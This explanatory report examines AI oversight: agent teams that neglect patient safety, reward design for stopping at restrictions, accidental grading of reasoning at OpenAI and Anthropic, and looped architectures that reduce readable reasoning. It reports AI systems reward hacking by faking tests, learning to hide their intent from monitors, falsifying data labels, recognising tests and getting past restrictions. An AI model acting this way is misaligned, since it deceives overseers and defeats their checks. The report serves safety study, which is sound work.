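Cutting off an agent's internet access protects outsiders during tests, but makes the tests less like real use. An agent that behaves well on a simulated website may encounter login pages or errors on the real site that weren't in the simulation. Labs could make their simulations more realistic, or allow limited access to sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

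### Why teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. They compared single agents with teams of nine (one project manager and eight coders), all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

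The researchers gave the agents two goals that they could not both meet. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the 28 and no one else would have spent an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how many cases to miss to save money.

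Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A lab can't predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from the team's performance on another task.

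Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did discover it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agents' advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model.

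Putting agents in a group chat or having them review one another's work did not consistently help them catch more problems, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety issues. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable remedy also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Even then, the Opus 4.6 teams fell 8 points short on the recommender.

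The teams used only Claude models, and the researchers built the conflict between safety and cost into the tasks, so other teams may behave differently. The remedy also adds a risk, because an agent with authority to change every file needs broad permissions and could do more harm than an ordinary coder if it went wrong.

### Long runs compared with shorter ones

People already want agents for long jobs. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, about 70% of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than an hour. The share who had given it a task of more than eight hours was small but growing fastest. Long runs are also useful in science, where a mathematical proof may require days of failed attempts. In defence, an agent looking for flaws in a hospital's software should keep trying after its first approach fails, though the same persistence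 got OpenAI's model past its restrictions.

A lab could keep some of these benefits by adding checkpoints where the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work. Reviewing at fixed intervals takes a lot of time. OpenAI's researchers were using about 25 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human workday. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of those hours would take just over four hours, or half the workday. Companies whose agents spend most of their time waiting for human input will want fewer checkpoints.

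It would take less human time to stop agents only before actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing, deleting data or contacting a stranger. A monitor could watch the rest of the run and alert a person when something looked wrong. In the GitHub case, a stop before publication would have been enough, provided the agent could not get around it.

Narrower permissions can help with that. An agent that analyses data may need to read a database without being able to change it, and it rarely needs access to the whole internet. These limits slow down honest agents that turn out to need more access. Someone also has to set the limits up correctly, and Anthropic's July incident began with a mistake in the set-up.

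Labs can also change what they train agents to value. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

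Training a model to follow such a code would mean changing its rewards. If only finished tasks earn a reward, a model that stops at a restriction gets zero, while one that breaks the rule gets the full reward whenever the grader misses the violation. If the grader catches 70% of violations and gives them zero, breaking the rule earns an average of 0.3 of the full reward. Stopping and reporting the obstacle would have to earn more than that for training to favour it.

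But if stopping earned 0.5, a model could also score higher by inventing an obstacle whenever it had less than an even chance of finishing a task honestly. The lab would therefore need a grader that can tell real obstacles from invented ones. It could start by mixing tasks that are impossible without breaking a rule with hard tasks that the model can finish honestly, then measure how often the model stops on each kind.

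## Choosing training methods that keep reasoning readable

A grader that has to tell real obstacles from invented ones could read the model's chain of thought, where the model may have written that it was making an obstacle up. But if the grader then lowers the score, the model may learn to keep inventing obstacles without writing that it is doing so. A lab therefore has to decide whether the reasoning text may affect the reward. OpenAI has tried to keep them separate since its first reasoning model, and Anthropic now has a similar policy, but both companies have accidentally broken their own rule.

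### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes through a fixed number of layers in order. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to continue it on the next piece, and only the text can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. The text therefore works as the model's memory, like the paper a person uses for long division.

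Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers have to write out some of their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks. A model could use ordinary words as a private code, but pretraining on human text makes it tend to use them as people do. Models also write out reasoning on easy tasks, but overseers can rely less on this habit because those tasks don't require it.

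Suppose a model has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. If the grader checks only the program, the reasoning affects the reward only through the program it leads to. A note in the reasoning about faking a test doesn't lower the reward, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to leave it out.

Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time, cheating always passes the tests, and the lab subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the text mentions cheating.

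| What the model does | Average reward, outcome only | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than open cheating, as the lab intended. Silent cheating still earns the highest reward, so RL will reinforce it if the model ever tries it. The lab could avoid this by detecting the cheat in the program itself, but then it would have little need to score the text.

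### OpenAI's test of penalising bad thoughts

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While training a reasoning model on coding tasks, they had another model, GPT-4o, check its chain of thought for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. According to The Decoder, two ways of cheating affected nearly all the training environments, and staff had to fix the loopholes by hand. In one case, the model replaced 19 project files with copies that did nothing, until all the tests passed.

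GPT-4o, the monitor, was good at catching the model's cheating, partly because the model often wrote out its plan. Futurism's *Preeminent Prevaricators* reports that "Let's hack" was a common line. The researchers then penalised the model during training when the monitor found such thoughts. The model kept cheating but stopped writing out its intent, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

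A lab that made the same mistake might take it for a success, because the number of flagged attempts would fall. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that models "can learn to hide their intent" under strong supervision. That doesn't mean they always will, and a light penalty or a different kind of scoring might do less harm. But to tell whether a model had stopped cheating or only learned to hide it, the lab would need a way to detect cheating that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

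### The 2025 position paper

Four months later, in July 2025, Korbak and colleagues published their paper as a joint position. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, Pachocki among them. They describe readable reasoning as an opportunity that developers could easily lose, in four ways:

- **More RL on outcomes.** Developers used to train models mostly on text that people had written or judged, which favoured plain language. RL on outcomes doesn't, and with enough of it the reasoning may drift away from readable English.
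- **Scoring the reasoning.** A developer might reward reasoning for being short, tidy or inoffensive, and the text would then be a poorer guide to how the model makes decisions.
- **Indirect pressure.** Training final answers to look good can change the reasoning too, since the same weights often produce both. And if a lab reads the reasoning to find loopholes and closes the ones it finds, the cheats that survive may be those the model never wrote about.
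- **New model designs.** A model that can do long reasoning in its internal numbers may not need to write any of it down.

The authors want developers to measure monitorability and take it into account, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint if it falls during training. They do not call for a ban on scoring the reasoning, and they think a developer might reasonably do it if it greatly improved alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability.

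The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, turned much of this into recommended norms in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026). It advises developers, "all else equal", to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", but says that other considerations may override this advice. That exception is broad enough that a company that wanted to score its models' reasoning could probably justify doing so.

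### OpenAI's rule and what it costs

Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw the potential of monitoring the chain of thought while it was still developing reasoning models. When it released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users. If users could read all of it, they would find some of it rude, alarming or embarrassing, and the company would be under pressure to train those parts away. Korbak and colleagues share this worry, so they make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users.

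Hiding the text also protects OpenAI's business, because rivals could otherwise train their own models on this output from a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Pachocki says this reason has always been secondary to monitorability. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons when it launched the model. Outsiders can't check how the company ranked the two, and hiding the text would have made commercial sense even if it did nothing for safety. The decision not to score the text is better evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI gave up a training signal that might have improved the product.

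That signal could be valuable. In process supervision, a grader scores individual steps of the reasoning as well as the result. This might teach a model to reason more safely and could help on long tasks where nobody can easily judge the outcome. A strict rule against scoring the reasoning text rules out such methods before anyone knows how well they would work.

Keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance in other ways too. In The Neuron's *OpenAI Researcher Explains How AI Hides Its Thinking* (2026), Baker discusses the "monitorability tax", which is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra money it spends, to keep reasoning readable. One suggestion is to replace a bigger model with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model probably does more of its work in text that overseers can see, but the lab has to pay for the extra text.

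### How OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had exposed the reasoning of several released models to graders during RL. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*. The company found the problem by building a system that detects such exposure automatically and running it on past training.

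OpenAI showed a draft of its account to outside researchers, and Redwood Research responded with *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores and found no effect it could easily measure. Its general monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. As a further check, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

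Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about releasing these models. The remaining concern was about things a model writes very rarely. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the graded attempts and lost reward only then, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million, since the grader scored 1.5% of all attempts. (The review gives 150 by mistake.) The general monitorability score might not change, but in a very large training run, those penalties could be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

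The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at around 3%. OpenAI had also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But the experiments looked at other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare admissions may disappear with less grading. The reviewer points out that the public evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

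### Anthropic's repeated exposures

A month earlier, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had disclosed a larger exposure. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

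Anthropic published new estimates in August, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Share of RL episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. These estimates are also lower bounds. The company admitted that it had several times believed it had removed nearly all the leaks and then found more. Its new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, according to Webull.

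Anthropic uses SHADE-Arena to test whether its models can complete a hidden side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. When writing long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. That rate is still low, but an agent that works all day would get many chances. In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that by August the company believed the exposure had substantially damaged monitorability, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

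Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes earlier lapses. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to staff whether to prevent this. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training environments and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

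The same critique praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, shortly before OpenAI's disclosure. Even well-informed outsiders evidently can't tell from a company's stated rule, or from samples of its models' reasoning, whether the company has followed the rule.

### When messages carry the reasoning

Even a lab that prevents such accidents will find the rule harder to keep as agents do more of their work in conversation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, much of which the company has to supervise.

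Suppose an agent can't find this year's sales figures and sends another agent a message proposing to use last year's without telling the client. The message is both part of the agent's reasoning and an action that affects the work. A lab can hardly avoid scoring such messages, since agents might otherwise learn to mislead each other or their users. But penalising this one may teach the model not to write such plans down anywhere.

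*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested in small experiments whether penalising a model's output also changes its reasoning. In one, a model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, reasoning first and then giving an answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised it for using the word "detector" in the answer but not in the reasoning. They found that the penalty can spread, making the word rarer in the reasoning too, though avoiding one word is very different from concealing a plan.

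Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this matters more than the accidents. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't clearly separate reasoning from output and sometimes reason in the output. Training on the output would then also shape the reasoning. If that is right, a lab could prevent every accidental leak to its graders and still end up with reasoning that leaves out what overseers most want to know.

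Models can also inherit habits from earlier models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A lab that starts following the rule today may therefore still be training on text shaped by the old incentives.

Pachocki gives two further reasons for the decline: models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI still considers the method critical for studying its Astra models, and Pachocki hopes to improve it, partly by combining it with monitors that read a network's internal activity.

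### What the reasoning leaves out

A more basic objection is that chains of thought were never a complete account of how models reach their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

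Reasoning models have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and examined the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. More recently, Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals and found signs in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts that the model was registering that it might be in a test, without saying so in the text.

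Anthropic accepts the objection and says that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It defends the weaker claim that Mythos Preview does much better on complex tasks when it can write out its reasoning, and probably doesn't get that benefit on topics that don't appear in the written reasoning. Any reasoning it doesn't write out has to fit into a single pass through its layers. A short hint can influence an answer this way, but a long plan to sabotage an experiment would be much harder to work out.

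This argument would fail if the words had a hidden meaning. Anthropic tested for this by replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did as well as before, so it was apparently using the words for their ordinary meaning. In another test, Mythos Preview gained a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. It was evidently doing some work that the text did not show, but Anthropic considers this hidden work much weaker than written reasoning, because its steps can't build on one another.

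Chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore better at detecting misbehavior than at ruling it out. If an agent writes that it will copy a password, someone should stop it. If it writes nothing suspicious, that is some evidence against a long, complicated scheme but very little against harm that takes a single step, such as quietly doing poor work on a safety experiment. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

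### Training for readability

A lab might do better to train for readable reasoning than to avoid training the reasoning text at all. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that training pressure on this text need not lead a model to hide things. It proposes rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output, measured as mutual information. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to cheat or not. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about the cheating if the text always shows which the model will do, and none if the text looks the same either way.

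The method needs no labels for good and bad behaviour. Let *X* be the task, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the feature of the output that an overseer cares about, such as whether it cheats. Then

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output, and training increases it. The first term on the right is what the reasoning reveals about cheating, and the second is what it reveals about everything else. The whole increase could be in the second term, for example if the model described its program's layout in great detail but never mentioned the faked test. The first term can't fall if training only adds information about the output, but a lab would have to check that assumption.

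Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried this objective on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, and recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe behaviour in undamaged models. These results suggest that a lab could add a separate training stage for readability and still avoid penalising the reasoning for bad thoughts. The method doesn't yet make accidental grading harmless, because repairing a known fault in a test model is easier than finding an unknown one in a frontier model.

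### Checks before and during training

Before a training run starts, a lab can check that its graders don't see the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that all 100 samples miss the problem is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, 100 samples will miss it 99% of the time, and the lab would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of catching it. Software can check many more episodes by changing the reasoning in each one, leaving everything else alone, and testing whether the reward changes.

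During training, the lab can test checkpoints for several signs that the model's reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an easy method in which a language model scores the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The lab can also repeat Anthropic's paraphrase test and measure how much the model can do without written reasoning. It can also track whether the model can reshape its reasoning in ways that make it harder to monitor, an ability OpenAI has studied.

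These tests might not reveal that a model had stopped mentioning its cheating. To find that out, the lab needs tasks with known loopholes, where it can detect cheating from the model's actions alone. Suppose an early checkpoint cheats on 200 of 1,000 such tasks and writes about it in 180 cases, while a later one cheats on 150 and writes about it in 30. A monitor that checks only the text would show an 83% fall in cheating, though it had fallen by only 25%. The lab should then stop the run, look for whatever in training is discouraging the model from writing about its cheating, and restart from the earlier checkpoint. It also has to avoid using these tasks to calculate the reward, or the model will learn to behave well on them in particular.

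## Choosing model designs that can reason without text

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought only protects reasoning that a model writes down. A lab can also choose a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning latently, meaning in its internal numbers rather than in text. A monitor that reads only text can't follow this reasoning. The lab has to choose the design before pretraining, and changing it later means repeating much of the training.

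This was mostly a worry about future models until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model that reportedly used a modest form of latent reasoning. It was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but whether the design was the cause is still in dispute.

### How a looped transformer works

A standard transformer turns each token, or small piece of text, into a long list of numbers. It passes the list once through every layer, each with its own weights, before writing the next token. A 60-layer model therefore takes 60 sequential steps before it has to write something.

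A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once, a technique also known as recurrent depth. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) studies a version in which a few opening layers process the input, a middle block runs several times with the same weights, and a few closing layers produce the next token. The block's output goes straight back into the block as numbers, so the model writes no text between loops.

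Suppose a lab loops 20 of the 60 layers and runs the other 40 once:

steps per token = layers used once + (looped layers × number of loops)

With eight loops, the model runs 40 + (20 × 8) = 200 steps. It still stores only 60 layers of weights, but it can run more than three times as many steps before it writes anything.

A lab can use a design that reasons without text to get better reasoning from a smaller model. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Its scores on reasoning tests rose, sometimes dramatically, as it looped more, up to the point where it used as much compute as a model with 50 billion weights. It needed no special training data. The researchers argue that loops can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

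It is less clear how much compute looping saves. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Schwethelm and colleagues got a less favorable result when they trained 116 small models that all did the same number of layer computations per token, some by reusing a block two, four or eight times. Running a block four times was worth about 1.9 separate blocks. One looped model with 410 million weights did as well as a standard model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as a standard model with a billion. Looping therefore saved memory for weights but wasted some compute. However, this study measured how well models predict text, and earlier comparisons found that looped models match or beat standard ones on reasoning tests.

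Looping could still save compute by replacing written reasoning. In the 60-layer example, writing one more token takes another 60 steps, while one more loop takes 20. If a loop did as much useful work as a written token, it would need a third of the compute. But unless the model could adjust the number of loops, it would also run the extra loop on tokens that didn't need it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop also adds delay and increases the memory a model needs while running. Labs therefore have commercial reasons to use a few loops and, so far, to avoid using many.

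### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose comparing such designs by their opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing an intermediate step that people can read. This is roughly the number of sequential steps between pieces of readable text.

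Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because layers differ in how much arithmetic they contain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and treat operations that can happen at the same time as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, since a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Finding the shortest possible computation is usually too hard, so they calculate upper limits on its length. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

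The measure is most useful for showing how much designs differ. The table counts each layer as a step and extends the 60-layer example to other designs that the DeepMind researchers analysed.

| Design | Steps between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 |
| 20 layers looped 4 times | 120 |
| 20 layers looped 8 times | 200 |
| 1,000 latent "thoughts", each fed back in as numbers instead of text | 60,000 |
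| Unreadable memory that the model keeps updating across tasks | No fixed limit |

A few loops make a model somewhat deeper than today's models. Repeatedly feeding the final numbers back in makes it hundreds or thousands of times deeper. Researchers call that kind of reasoning "neuralese", and a model that relied on it might write down only its answer.

Redwood Research has since adapted the measure so that a lab can work it out from its design and training plan, before spending anything on training. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the depth of a standard transformer is approximately

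depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. (Both logarithms are rounded up.) With 60 layers, *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps, for a total of 4,920. The version with 200 layer steps would come to about 16,400. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, so eight loops would take a fairly ordinary model close to the current maximum.

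The formula also explains why ordinary growth is less worrying. Doubling the text a model can read adds only one step per layer, and doubling *d* adds four. Developers have made models think longer mainly by having them write more, which leaves the depth between tokens almost unchanged.

Depth measures how much reasoning a model could do unseen, which may be more than it actually does. Low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human text, even if later RL has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. They accept this because nobody can predict before training how garbled the reasoning will become. They also say their method overrates one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because of a long series of tiny calculations that probably contribute little to its reasoning.

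### The report about Astra and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. The technique had improved Astra's performance, but it would make less of the thinking of Astra and similar models visible. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development.

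Safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, the company had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the agents' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was also investing heavily in reading chains of thought to defend against future attacks.

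Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He still expected monitoring to get harder, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

If the figure is right, Astra is far from neuralese. GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't do much reasoning in a single pass, which is why later models needed to write out their reasoning. In the running example, doubling the depth of a 60-layer model takes four loops, and the deeper model still has to write out most of a long argument.

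But the comparison with GPT-4 may understate how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-4 or any later model. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's most capable models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. They write that even a doubling would take years among ordinary transformers.

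Many critics worried more about the models that would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki was an obvious person to ask because, as TNW pointed out, he had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report such changes.

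### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI measures monitorability by giving Astra a task and having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer. To score well, the monitor must detect the behavior when it occurred and not report it when it didn't.

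OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Testers might tell it to reason only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of this test and measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without written reasoning.

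| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, for reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Maths time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Monitor that reads only the reasoning (OpenAI) | Better | Worse at most lengths |
| Monitor that sees only the actions (OpenAI) | Worse | Better |
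| Monitor that sees both (OpenAI) | Better | Worse at most lengths |

The older GPT-5.5 Thinking had scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's controllability test, so the ability was already growing before Astra.

Most of the gap in monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed, but not all. In one set of health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion swayed Astra's answers, but its chains of thought justified those answers as if it had reached them independently.

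The most striking figure, 30.9 minutes, is more than eight times Sol's. AISI warned that it may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's own tests also showed a large increase in what Astra could do without written reasoning, so this ability probably did grow, even if the AISI figure is wrong about how much. AISI could still generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was written in a more compressed style than that of earlier models.

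Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed to write down.

OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that misbehaves half as often may be safer overall even if it is harder to monitor. But OpenAI's production monitors read reasoning as well as actions. If the simulation used similar monitors, Astra could have got fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less.

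Apollo Research also tested Astra before release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But at one setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The case for releasing a less readable model rested on its good behaviour, which is harder to interpret when the model recognises tests.

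### What could explain the decline

OpenAI holds that architecture did not cause the decline, but its system card says only that the company is "quite confident" architectural changes don't account for the rise in *controllability*. OpenAI observed that Astra's controllability increased during RL, unlike that of earlier models, and said it was still looking for the reason. The card doesn't rule out that looping helped Astra do more without writing, the ability that shortened its reasoning and caused most of the gap.

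Pachocki attributes that ability to better pretraining. A model that has learned more from its data can take larger reasoning steps in a single pass, just as an experienced chess player sees at once what a beginner has to work out. Models have been improving at unwritten reasoning for several generations, which fits this explanation.

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, supported part of each account. It found that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" both improve reasoning without text, while RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The study does not establish how much each factor contributed to Astra, but it makes it hard to argue that architecture is irrelevant. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth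 being a significant factor.

Another possible explanation is that Astra's reasoning was accidentally exposed to graders, as happened with some earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI is fairly confident that nothing significant of this kind happened with Astra, but outsiders can't check. Accidental grading would also explain the rise in controllability better than it would explain the model's ability to solve maths problems in a single pass.

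Some of these explanations can be tested. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, then checking the result against the historical trend. Suppose the trend implied that any model as capable as Astra should manage 8 minutes of maths without written reasoning. General progress would then explain the rise from 3.6 minutes to 8, and something else would have to explain the rest of the rise.

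To find out how much looping contributed, OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data with the same compute, one looped and one standard. If the looped model managed 12 minutes and the standard one 11, looping would be a minor factor. If the standard model managed only 5, looping would be a major factor. Testing both models before and after RL would show how much RL added. OpenAI may well have run comparisons like this, since it could hardly have chosen the design without them, but it has not published enough for anyone else to work out how much each factor contributed to Astra's results.

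If looping caused much of the decline in readability, a lab can get readable reasoning back by giving up loops. But if greater capability caused it, every lab will lose readable reasoning as its models improve, and avoiding loops will only delay the loss.

### Why a lab may accept a less readable design

Suppose a lab could serve its customers for $80 million a month with a looped model, but would need $100 million a month to serve them equally well with a model that reasons in readable text. The $20 million difference is its monthly monitorability tax. Nobody outside the labs knows how large the real tax is. Schwethelm and colleagues' results suggest that it might be small for pretraining, but it could be large for a company that pays for trillions of tokens of written reasoning.

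Keeping a model's reasoning readable also benefits the lab, because it helps staff find faulty training tasks and investigate accidents. But much of the benefit goes to others, such as companies that a rogue agent might attack, so a lab that counts only its own gains will do less than it should to keep reasoning readable. Latent reasoning has another commercial advantage, because rivals can't copy reasoning that a model never writes.

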